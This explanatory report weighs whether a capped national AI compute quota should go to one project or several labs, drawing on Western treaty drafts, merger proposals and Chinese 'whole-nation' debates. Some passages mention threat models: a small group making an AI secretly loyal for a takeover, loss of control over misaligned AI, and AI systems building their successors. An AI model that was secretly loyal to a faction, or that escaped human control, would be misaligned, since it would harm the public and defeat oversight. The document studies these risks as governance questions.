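# One national AI project or several labs: dividing a capped national compute quota

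## What is a capped national compute quota, and who could receive it?

A national compute quota is an upper limit on the total computing power that all AI developers in a country may use. A treaty could set it, or a country could impose it on itself by law. No report up to early December 2026 shows a government operating one, so it remains a proposal. If a country had a quota, someone would have to decide whether to give all of it to one national project or divide it among several competing labs.

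"Compute" means computing power, both the specialised chips that train and run AI systems and the work those chips do. Engineers measure it by counting either chips or arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects, which makes them much easier to govern. A big training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can spot it. Owners can keep other people away from their chips, and inspectors can measure what the chips can do. Very few firms make the best chips: the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the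 lithography machines needed to make them. So governments that want to limit AI tend to look at chips first.

### What a cap could count

People use the phrase "compute cap" for several different things. At least four are worth keeping apart:

- A limit on total chips. This caps how fast a country can compute, though a patient lab can still reach a very large run by letting it go on for longer.
- A limit on total operations a year. This works like a budget, whatever number of chips the country owns.
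- A limit on any single training run, usually called a per-run limit. It holds for every developer alike and has nothing to do with how many runs the country carries out.
- A limit on cluster size, that is, on how many chips may work together. It restrains training indirectly, through time.

Only the first two produce a national quota, but most of the concrete proposals contain the last two. A 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, rests on a "Moratorium Threshold". Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" to mean physical limits on the connections between chips. Two sets of bills in the US Congress also belong here. One would pause AI systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and the other would put a moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts. Neither would give the country a total to divide. This account of the bills relies on Heffernan (2026),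 *Democrats' AI curbs are the dumbest idea in Washington*, a hostile opinion column that is useful only for the facts of the bills.

Larsen and Dean (2026) recently proposed a fifth kind in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Companies would publish how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research and 19 percent in serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI systems improving AI, by a year. The compute allowed under a share cap grows with the company's chips, so this kind doesn't fix a national amount either.

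A made-up example shows the difference between a national total and a per-run limit. Suppose a country may perform 10^27 operations a year, about what 32,000 H100s (a common Nvidia data-centre chip) would perform running all year at half their top speed. That is a small quota, since the largest data centres hold more than 100,000 chips, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. If one project receives the whole quota, its largest possible run in a year is 10^27 operations. If five labs receive equal shares, the largest possible run is 2 × 10^26, so the country's biggest model could have at most a fifth of the training compute under the same treaty and national total.

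If there is also a per-run limit of 10^25, the single project can do a hundred runs of that size and the five labs can do twenty each. Pooling the quota then lets one organization do more runs, but not larger ones. A looser limit of 5 × 10^26 constrains the single project but not the five labs, whose shares are smaller than that. Pooling then raises the largest possible run by a factor of 2.5, instead of five with no limit.

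If Q is the yearly quota, s the largest share that any one lab holds and L the per-run limit, then the largest run within a year is at most the smaller of s × Q and L. Actual runs would be smaller, because labs also use compute for experiments and for customers. The tighter L is, the less the choice between one project and many labs affects the size of the country's largest run. The formula doesn't measure how much more capable a bigger run makes a model.

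Arms control treaties have used both kinds of limit. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons, much as a per-run limit would cap each training run. The 1991 START treaty capped each side's national total at 6,000 deployed warheads.

### A worked case: the MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed text of a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as one example of such an agreement, and the full report describes its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

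Three of those numbers concern training. States would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times that limit. States would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on any existing model. This rule is aimed at the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of which have weights that anyone can download. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted.

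To back up these limits, any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored site within 120 days. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could easily reach the monitored range but would find the forbidden range impractical.

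The articles on training, chips and chip production set no national total for compute. The closest provision lets the agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, limit the world's yearly output of AI chips so that nobody stockpiles enough to break out quickly. It has no rule for sharing that output among countries. A state that joined would therefore face a ceiling on each training run and close supervision of every large cluster, but would have no compute allowance to distribute.

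A country would also keep nearly all the choices about its own industry. The obligations fall on each state and on "any entity within its jurisdiction", so government laboratories and private companies face the same limits, and a country may have any number of either. Chips must move into monitored sites, but their owners keep them. A large data centre could stay where it is, while the owner of a small cluster might have to ship it to a bigger site and use it remotely, much as cloud customers do already. Scher and colleagues point out that the American government could take the chips by eminent domain, with compensation, but they don't require it. Each state would need a domestic agency to police restricted research, and it would choose the agency and the penalties itself.

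The draft cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. If that holds, a quota fixed in operations would, after two years, be equivalent to one nine times as large, and a cap that nobody revises would become looser every month. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms too, which is probably the most contested part of the plan. It also stops frontier training altogether, so rival labs would have little to compete over except running existing models and training small ones. Who should receive the quota matters much more under a softer deal that lets each country go on training large models within a total.

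### Who could receive the quota

A country with a capped compute quota could give all of it to a state laboratory, run as a government department or by a contractor. It could let its leading companies merge and license the merged company. It could charter a consortium by statute, to which the companies, the government and perhaps universities would contribute staff and chips; Sastry and colleagues list a joint AI "megaproject" among the things that compute policy could support. The country could also pick two labs, so that each has a rival, or divide the quota among many, in which case it would also need a rule for setting the shares.

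| Recipient | Number of projects | Likely owner | Who decides what it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | One | The state | Officials, or a contractor they hire |
| Merged company | One | Shareholders | The board, within the terms of a licence |
| Chartered consortium | One | Members, the state or both | A governing body that the charter sets up |
| Two labs | Two | Private, public or one of each | Each lab's management, or a ministry above both |
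| Many labs | Several | Mostly shareholders | Each lab, subject to whoever allots the shares |

The columns of the table cover three separate questions: how many projects there are, who owns them, and who controls them, meaning who can start a run, stop it or decide who may use the model. People debating "nationalising AI" or "a Manhattan Project for AI" often treat these as one question. But the number of projects doesn't determine who owns them. A state could own three competing laboratories, and a single project could belong entirely to private investors.

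The owner of an AI project may not fully control it. Under the MIRI draft, a company would own its data centre and chips, but an inspector from a foreign government could veto a training run there. American nuclear plants face a milder form of outside control, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeping two resident inspectors at each commercial plant, whoever owns it. Control can range from a condition in a contract to direct command. Five private labs that all need the same official's signature before a large run are formally five projects, but in practice fewer. A consortium whose board includes rival companies and a legislature's appointees is one project under shared control.

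The MIRI draft makes it easy to confuse bringing chips together with bringing developers together. Three labs could rent space in the same guarded building and train three competing models there. So a treaty that forces a country to gather its chips into a few sites for inspection does not commit the country to a single project.

### Where things stand

As far as public accounts show, no agreement between the United States and China caps compute. In September 2026 the two governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). No report of that exchange seems to have appeared by 4 December.

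Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that competition would continue as before and that Washington was tightening its limits on chip sales to China and on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips. VOA noted that the understanding appears in none of the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) found that neither side had explained how it would work. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate to keep AI under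 human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute. VOA also reports that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which makes a treaty quota hard to imagine during his term.

A domestic law looks somewhat less remote. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue for starting with American rules and extending them abroad later, partly because slower American labs would leave Chinese labs less to copy or steal. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of pending bills, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), reports interest from both parties in rules for frontier models, but the scope and timing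 of any law are uncertain under a divided government. For now, the companies operate under an accord that their chief executives signed with Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mostly about audits.

In the newest proposal from inside the industry, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that a 14-day version already operates inside Anthropic. This isn't a quota either, because it would slow improvement without limiting how much compute a country may use.

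## What have Western proposals for a single AI project said?

There seems to be no detailed Western plan for giving a national compute quota to a single lab. The closest thing is a debate, which began around 2023, over whether the West should merge its leading labs. Most people on both sides assume that labs will keep buying more chips. The project they debate is usually meant to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at nearly any mental task, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

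### An American project

The best-known proposal comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project under way between late 2026 and 2028. Western labs would agree to merge, "more-or-less 'voluntarily'". Cloud companies, labs and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts, and the Pentagon would treat it much like Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power. Aschenbrenner admits that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction. Companies make parts for American nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them hold a finished one.

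His reasons concern espionage and control more than the size of training runs. He thinks private labs can't stop Chinese intelligence from stealing model weights, and that this is almost enough reason for a single project. He doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control something he compares to a nuclear arsenal, and he argues that courts, laws and a professional army have long kept the government's power in check. He expects competing labs to rush through the most dangerous period, whereas a merged project could give up some of its lead to do safety work. He also wants the West to use every chip it can find to beat authoritarian states.

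Aschenbrenner says that all this is mainly a forecast, and that the project might be badly run. As of early December 2026, the period he named is just beginning and the leading labs are still separate companies.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress for authority for the executive branch to sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also asked for a "DX" rating for the AI supply chain, which puts defence orders at the front of a supplier's queue.

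Neither of these would merge any labs. The government could use the contracts to pay five competitors as easily as one, so the name "Manhattan Project" suggests far more consolidation than the text contains. The Decoder's headline, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, attributes to Congress what was only advice to Congress. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) gives the aim as outpacing China in its bid for technological supremacy, which is a reason to spend more but does not settle whether to spend it on one lab.

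*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the security argument most bluntly, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. It cites the commission's recommendation as one of many calls for "deeper government involvement", a phrase that could also cover guards and background checks at several separate companies.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) comes closer to the quota question because it includes a government plan to move existing compute from some companies to another. It is a month-by-month story about an imaginary leading lab, OpenBrain. In August 2027, White House officials worry that America may lose its lead and make a contingency plan to take the data centres of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. They would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry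 for national defence. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute would rise from 20 to 50 percent, at a time when all American companies together have 70 percent and China's leading lab, DeepCent, has 10. In one of the two endings, the US combines its leading projects. Outside researchers then join the merged lab to help make its AI safe, and the developers return to a design that preserves the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes down.

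Pooling compute has limits even in this story. China has already put nearly all its compute into DeepCent, which still progresses only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has too little compute. The story is fiction, so it is evidence only of what its writers find plausible.

### A project shared among allies

Some writers accept the case for one project but don't want one country to own it. The strictest plan is Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis's *Multinational AGI Consortium*, or MAGIC, from 2023. Its member states would fund a single, highly secure institution to develop advanced AI, and they would enforce a moratorium on such work everywhere else. They would share the benefits and leave narrow AI systems alone. The paper sets aside whether this is politically possible.

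Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a looser partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US would make most of the decisions after consulting the others, and the clusters would sit on American soil under American security. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds for the US and several allies, though he concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The partnership would start with a pilot and buy a bigger cluster only if the pilot went well.

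Belfield gives three reasons to include allies and companies in a single project. They would share costs that he expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They have things the United States needs, including Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chip factories, and British and Canadian researchers. And so many partners would be hard to talk into a secret first strike, so rivals would have less to fear. He thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, since the government would have to pay trillions for the companies or expropriate them and face lawsuits.

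He ranks an allied partnership, a purely national project and private companies on seven qualities. The allied partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding an adversarial race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second on security behind the national project, and last on feasibility. Private companies beat the national project on four of the seven, namely avoiding an adversarial race, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and feasibility, so his case for consolidation depends heavily on including allies. These rankings are one author's judgements, and he says he isn't trying to settle the debate.

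He would bring in the remaining labs by controlling the supply of chips, not by banning them from training large models. The newest chips would go first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Licensed companies would get older chips once the partnership had finished with them. A government with a quota could do much the same by deciding who gets compute, without ordering a merger.

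Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) goes into more detail about votes and shares. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models its plan on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would stay out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The US would hold 52 percent of the equity and votes, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries that stopped their own frontier training 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the rest, but only countries could vote.

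With those numbers the US would win any ordinary vote. For major decisions, such as releasing model weights or choosing what goals to give the AI, the plan requires two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The project would hire one or more companies to do the development, and members would ban frontier training outside the project. Half the data centres would be in the US, but leaders of every founding country could shut them down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, so no country could run the model alone.

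The author's main reason is that a project with no close competitor could slow down at dangerous moments, while the founders' veto would make it harder for one country to slide into dictatorship. He offers the plan tentatively and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. In January 2026 the group had no plans to take the work further, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). Another note in the series suggests that the single project might need a monopoly only on the most dangerous abilities, above all AI that does AI research, while others went on building tools for forecasting and similar uses.

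### Arguments against a national race

The strongest criticisms of an "AI Manhattan Project" are mostly about racing China, and they bear only indirectly on the number of labs. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that an American bid to monopolise superintelligence would provoke China and other rivals, because it could let the US overpower them. They expect states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A single national project would be an obvious target for sabotage.

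Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if both assumptions are true, a rival has good reason to attack before it loses. Racing also makes developers more likely to lose control of the system, and whoever ends up holding such power at home could undermine democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could control the technology together and would be better off doing so.

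Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a US national project with three other futures. They work at MIRI, which also wrote the draft treaty on compute. They rate the risk from a national project "high" for loss of control, war and bad lock-in (a harmful regime that becomes permanent), and "low" for misuse by terrorists or criminals. They rate private development with light regulation "high" for loss of control and misuse, but "mid" for war and lock-in. So they judge that a single project would make misuse less likely but war and tyranny more likely. They don't think merging the labs would reduce the risk of loss of control, which worries MIRI most. They would rather build the means to halt frontier AI everywhere.

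They do see one advantage in a national project. The US would have fewer developers to coordinate if it decided to slow down, and the project could switch to working on how to enforce a halt if it judged its own plan too dangerous. They leave open whether a "national project" would be one giant lab or several under government direction.

People who design central projects worry about the race too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recalls that several atomic scientists later blamed their own haste on bad estimates of German and Soviet progress. In its view, Western observers have made the same mistake about Chinese AI. It recommends that the project have a unit to track China's real position, using evidence such as data-centre power use and chip smuggling. This advice also matters for a quota, because a country that overestimates its rival may pool its compute for no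 good reason.

### One project or several: the Forethought note

The most direct comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They ask what would change if the Western projects merged into one, and find four main effects.

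| Issue | Effect of having one project | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western labs | Less, as no competitors remain | Whether labs also compete to be safer; how well regulation could restrain several labs |
| Racing with China | Unclear: the US might speed up or slow down, and China might speed up | Whether pooled compute outweighs new delays; how strongly China reacts |
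| Concentration of power | More: no rival Western project, less public access to advanced AI, closer ties to the government | Whether markets, checks and balances can work inside one project; how concentrated power would become anyway |
| Security against theft | Unclear: fewer systems to protect and more money, but perhaps earlier and heavier attacks | How large the project grows; how well several labs could protect themselves |

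A faster American programme could reduce racing with China, because a country with a long lead can pause later without falling behind. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the US lead. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might create a single project of its own or try to slow the US down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A project presented to the public as a way to beat China would also be hard to pause.

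Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that the domestic benefit of a single project would be as large as it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other too, and competing labs have some reason to publish safety research and expose each other's faults.

They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would lose the competitors who now have both the skill and the motive to reveal wrongdoing. It would also feel less pressure to sell its best models to the public, which would leave everyone outside the project weaker. Because there is only one president, one project would be easier to draw close to the White House than five would. A small group could then more easily make the AI secretly loyal to itself and use it to take over the country, and few outside experts would be able to notice. Rules could reduce some of these risks, but a single project could abandon a rule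 more easily than a lab could escape its competitors.

Their overall view is that it's very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Pressed for a guess, they say that it is probably bad on balance, because of the concentration of power, and they list seven ways in which they could be wrong:

- One project might achieve good enough security when several could not.
- Regulation might fail to restrain competing Western labs, and they note that good regulation is hard in so new a field.
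- China might not speed up much, perhaps for lack of chips, so that centralising really would lengthen the American lead.
- Someone might design a single project that sells its services widely and can't be used for a coup. They have seen no convincing design.
- AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons might be so likely, or so terrible, that these risks outweigh dictatorship.
- The achievable version of one project might be very good, or the achievable version of several might be very bad.
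- Centralisation might be inevitable, which would make the whole comparison pointless.

Much depends on the fifth step. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended, below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. A reader who thinks it is 50 percent could accept every other step and still favour one project, if a merger lowered that risk. Hadshar and Davidson also think that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. In their view, the best path is to improve both options, for instance with a central project that does only the first stage of training and shares its models.

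They answer three arguments that a single project is inevitable. The first is that economies of scale favour fewer labs, but they reply that there is room for a second lab if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. The second is that a lab whose AI improves itself might leave all the others behind. They reply that the government could require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. The third is that heavy government involvement would lead to a merger, to which they reply that officials can be heavily involved through defence contracts without merging the labs. This last reply seems the strongest, since the commission's 2024 recommendations take that form.

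### What the US government has done

The closest thing to a national AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. In the order he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to build a shared platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data, and use it to train AI for research in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and critical materials. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

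Under the Genesis Mission, the labs work with the Energy Department on science but still compete to build the most capable general models, so it is not a single frontier project. The order doesn't merge the companies, move their chips or reserve the largest training runs for the state. If Washington had a quota to divide, the mission might be one of several claimants.

*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner article by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, describes a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts. By his account, they doubted that the government could manage AI research directly, because the talent works in a handful of private labs, but they saw a clear role for it in protecting those labs from spies. Laye wants to copy Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme that backed several competing vaccine makers. The government would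 set targets, help with compute and security, and leave the labs separate. He is "certain" that within a year this would produce AI able to do ten years of AI research in one, but he gives little evidence.

### Which arguments survive a cap

Few of these plans would work unchanged under a national quota. MAGIC is the most compatible, because its members would already forbid large training runs elsewhere. Belfield's partnership and the officials in *AI 2027* both treat chips as something to move from one developer to another, but neither case involves a legal ceiling on the total. A cap could rule out the trillion-dollar cluster Aschenbrenner wants, as well as the Intelsat plan's proposal to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. In the earlier example of five labs with equal shares, pooling the quota would give the project only five times one lab's compute, which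 is short of a tenfold increase.

Sharing costs is the weakest reason for a single project under a tight cap. The small quota used as an example earlier, about 32,000 H100 chips, would cost roughly $1 billion at 2025 prices, which several companies could pay alone. But a quota also makes pooling more valuable, because a lab that wants a bigger run can buy more chips today but could then only get them from another lab's share.

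The argument that the US needs a single project to beat China depends on whom the cap binds. If a treaty limits both countries, neither can win by building more data centres, and much of the commission's reasoning no longer applies. If the US caps only itself, the fear of falling behind grows, and so does the temptation to give one lab the whole quota.

Aschenbrenner's point about spies still applies under a compute cap. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a huge training run without using any quota, so a cap might make theft more attractive. His objection to private chief executives holding so much power doesn't depend on the amount of compute. Barnett and Scher's remark that one project would be simpler to stop doesn't either, although a government that hands out compute already has a way to stop several projects.

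A quota makes the worry about concentrated power worse. One of Hadshar and Davidson's answers to the claim that centralization is inevitable is that a profitable market leaves room for a second lab. Under a quota, a newcomer needs a grant of compute as well as money, and if one project holds nearly all the compute, there may be none left to grant. Hadshar and Davidson's proposal to make the leader sell older or weaker models would still work, because copying weights uses almost no compute, though running the models for customers would use some of the quota.

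The warning about provoking rivals is probably weaker if China has signed the same treaty and can inspect the data centres, because a merged lab with a fixed compute allowance looks less like a bid for world dominance. Without a treaty, Beijing would have only Washington's assurance that the cap was real, and might well see the merger as the start of a Manhattan Project.

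## What have Chinese proposals for a concentrated national AI effort said?

Chinese advocates of a national AI effort have their own counterpart to the Manhattan Project in "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the state programme that gave China nuclear bombs, missiles to carry them and, in 1970, its first satellite. The policy term for this approach is the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), in which the state concentrates officials, companies and researchers on one national goal. Chinese writers, like Western ones, argue about labs that face no legal cap on compute. But American export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, so complaints about wasted chips carry more weight there.

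### How the weapons programme worked

In January 1955, China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb, and at first they relied on Soviet help. According to *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025), the Soviet Union supplied equipment and sent nearly a thousand experts. It withheld the promised sample bomb in 1959 and recalled the experts the next year.

By then China's own atomic research had scattered. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialisation, officials had urged the whole country to do atomic research. In *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*, the historian Chen (2025) describes new atomic institutes in Xi'an, Wuhan and Guangzhou. In 1961 and 1962 the state merged the scattered institutes into a few centres.

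In 1962 the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry proposed testing a bomb within two years. The Politburo then set up a committee of Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. It checked the plans, made ministries cooperate and could move people, materials and money between them. That November the committee put the atomic bomb ahead of every other advanced weapon, and China tested one on 16 October 1964.

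China's bomb program had a central command, but many institutions did the work. The Chinese Academy of Sciences assigned more than 30 institutes to over 300 supporting projects, and universities, factories and local laboratories worked on others. Only one institute designed the weapons. According to Chen, work on nuclear power, medicine and farming stopped or shrank as soon as the state made the bomb a serious priority. A country that gave its whole compute quota to one frontier project could expect similar cuts to its other uses of AI.

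Admirers think the programme shows what a single authority with a clear task can do. Chen recommends the approach for today's big science projects. Jiang (2025), in *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system*, compares the programme to a battle of annihilation fought by five scientific armies and considers it proof of socialism's superiority. Deng Xiaoping later said that without the bombs and the satellite China would not have counted as an influential power.

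In the summer of 1961, with the economy close to collapse, defence-industry officials wanted to suspend the nuclear work and develop conventional arms. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led the programme, argued for continuing, and Zhou backed him. When the Hong Kong novelist and newspaper owner Louis Cha wrote that China should put its economy first, Foreign Minister Chen Yi replied that the country could do without trousers but not without the bomb. Jiao and Sun side firmly with the government.

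The programme is weaker evidence for AI than its admirers suggest, because its engineers knew that what they wanted to build would work. Jiao and Sun themselves say the underlying science was no secret by then. They also claim that China received no core technology from abroad, which fits badly with Nie's recollection, quoted in the same article, that the Soviets provided many key techniques. Neither they nor Chen compares the programme with one in which rival laboratories competed, so their histories can't show that a single command was faster.

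### The "new" whole-nation system

Xi Jinping revived the idea in October 2019. Matthew Johnson, a specialist in Chinese politics, explains in *How Xi's 'New National System' Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* that the Party still sets the goals but now expects markets to help distribute money and talent, and private firms to help shape the strategy as well as carry it out. Beijing credits the system with its lunar missions, the BeiDou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner.

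Those successes, like the bomb, repeated what other countries had already done. An editorial on the Chinese news site Yicai, quoted by Asia Times, called the system feasible because the technologies China wants "have already got clear references". That is a good reason to use it for airliners and lithography machines, which foreign companies already make. It applies to AI only while Chinese labs are following someone else, and is little help in deciding how to organise research that nobody has done yet.

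In 2023 Xi also created a Central Science and Technology Commission under the Party. According to IGCC (2025), a University of California institute on global conflict, this brings science leadership almost back to its Cold War form. Centralisation is less obvious below the leadership. In *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, Groenewegen-Lau (2024) found no public evidence that Beijing was concentrating resources on a short list of technologies. Other researchers had pieced together a list of about 50, which he considers far too many. He also found no clear priorities in research funding, investment, patents or publications.

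Groenewegen-Lau suggests that China's Olympic programme is a better comparison than the bomb programme. The state lets many athletes compete locally, promotes the best through several tiers, and judges them by their results against foreign competitors. He thinks exports take the place of medals for companies. A state that ran AI this way would want many labs in the lowest tier, even if it planned to back only a few in the highest.

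### Calls to concentrate

The most quoted proposal came from Zhu Songchun, a Peking University computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In March 2023 he asked the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body, to raise AGI to the rank of "Two Bombs, One Satellite". He said AGI was "equivalent to the 'atomic bomb' in the field of information technology". ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'* translates his remarks and other proposals from that year's political meetings.

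Zhu wanted national planning and Chinese-controlled "clusters" of research, industry and funding, but in the translated remarks he doesn't ask for a merger of labs or a single training run. In a January 2025 interview, which the Georgetown research centre CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that China should pursue several routes to general AI at once, including models of human cognition and methods that need little data. He thought China should not follow the American focus on large language models, which need a lot of data and compute. *'Giving machines a heart'* (Cai, 2025) reports that he also warned of "chaotic investment" in AI that year. Zhu did most to popularise the bomb analogy, but he would probably oppose putting a national quota into one very large language model. He also runs an institute that would stand to gain from a national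 programme.

Others at the 2023 meetings wanted to pool particular things:

| Who | What the state would bring together | What would stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 | Large technology companies and key research institutes, working together as China's "Microsoft + OpenAI" | Several national open-source model projects |
| Liu Qingfeng, head of the voice-recognition company iFlytek | A public computing platform and a shared data platform | Research institutes and start-ups, which would train their own models on the platform |
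| Kou Gang, a professor of data science | Computing centres across the country, under one scheduling network | Users of the network, including new companies meant to break up monopolies |

Kou came closest to arguing that competition wastes compute. He thought the few institutions building large models were imitating each other instead of cooperating, which he called a waste of resources for basic research. He also complained that computing centres in different provinces had busy and idle periods but no way to share the load. But he proposed sharing the machines and wanted more companies to use them.

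State media promoted the "hundred-model war", the idea that many competing foundation models (general models that developers adapt to particular tasks) would help China lead in AI. According to Colville's *Hundred Model War*, the phrase reminds some Chinese of heroic campaigns such as the Hundred Regiments Offensive of the 1940s. The best-known critic was Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu. According to the South China Morning Post (2023), he told a forum in Shenzhen that November that China had launched 238 large models by October, up from 79 in June. "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," he said. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu warns China's AI models rush risks wasting resources* (2023), he also observed that companies and even cities were stockpiling chips to train models from scratch. He repeated the criticism at the World AI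 Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, where he also mentioned wasted computing power.

Robin Li had an obvious interest in this, since Baidu had its own large model and would have gained from fewer rivals. But Fortune (2023) reported that analysts had also begun to sour on the large number of models, which they considered too similar.

The number of models is a poor measure of the waste, though. If 238 developers equally shared the small quota from the earlier example, 10^27 operations a year, each would have about 4 × 10^24, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 took to train. The loss from splitting compute so thinly would be that nobody could train a much larger model and labs would have almost nothing left for experiments. Many of the 238 were surely small, so their actual shares can't have been equal.

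Robin Li's remedy wouldn't necessarily produce a bigger model either. Running a million popular applications would take a great deal of compute, which would also count against a national quota. He wanted to move resources from training models to using them, which is a different aim from that of Aschenbrenner's single project.

### The case for many labs

The main Chinese argument against concentration is that the country's best AI work depends on people and companies the state doesn't run. The fullest English account is *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in The Cairo Review in 2026. It says the leading labs rely on young engineers, entrepreneurial rewards, open research networks, commercial customers and fierce competition between cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A lab under direct state command might have all the compute it wanted and still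 fall behind, because its best researchers had left or because it had to spend its time reporting to officials. The article cites Beijing's policy documents as evidence that it understands this, since they promise better pay, easier movement between firms and institutes, and access to compute for private companies.
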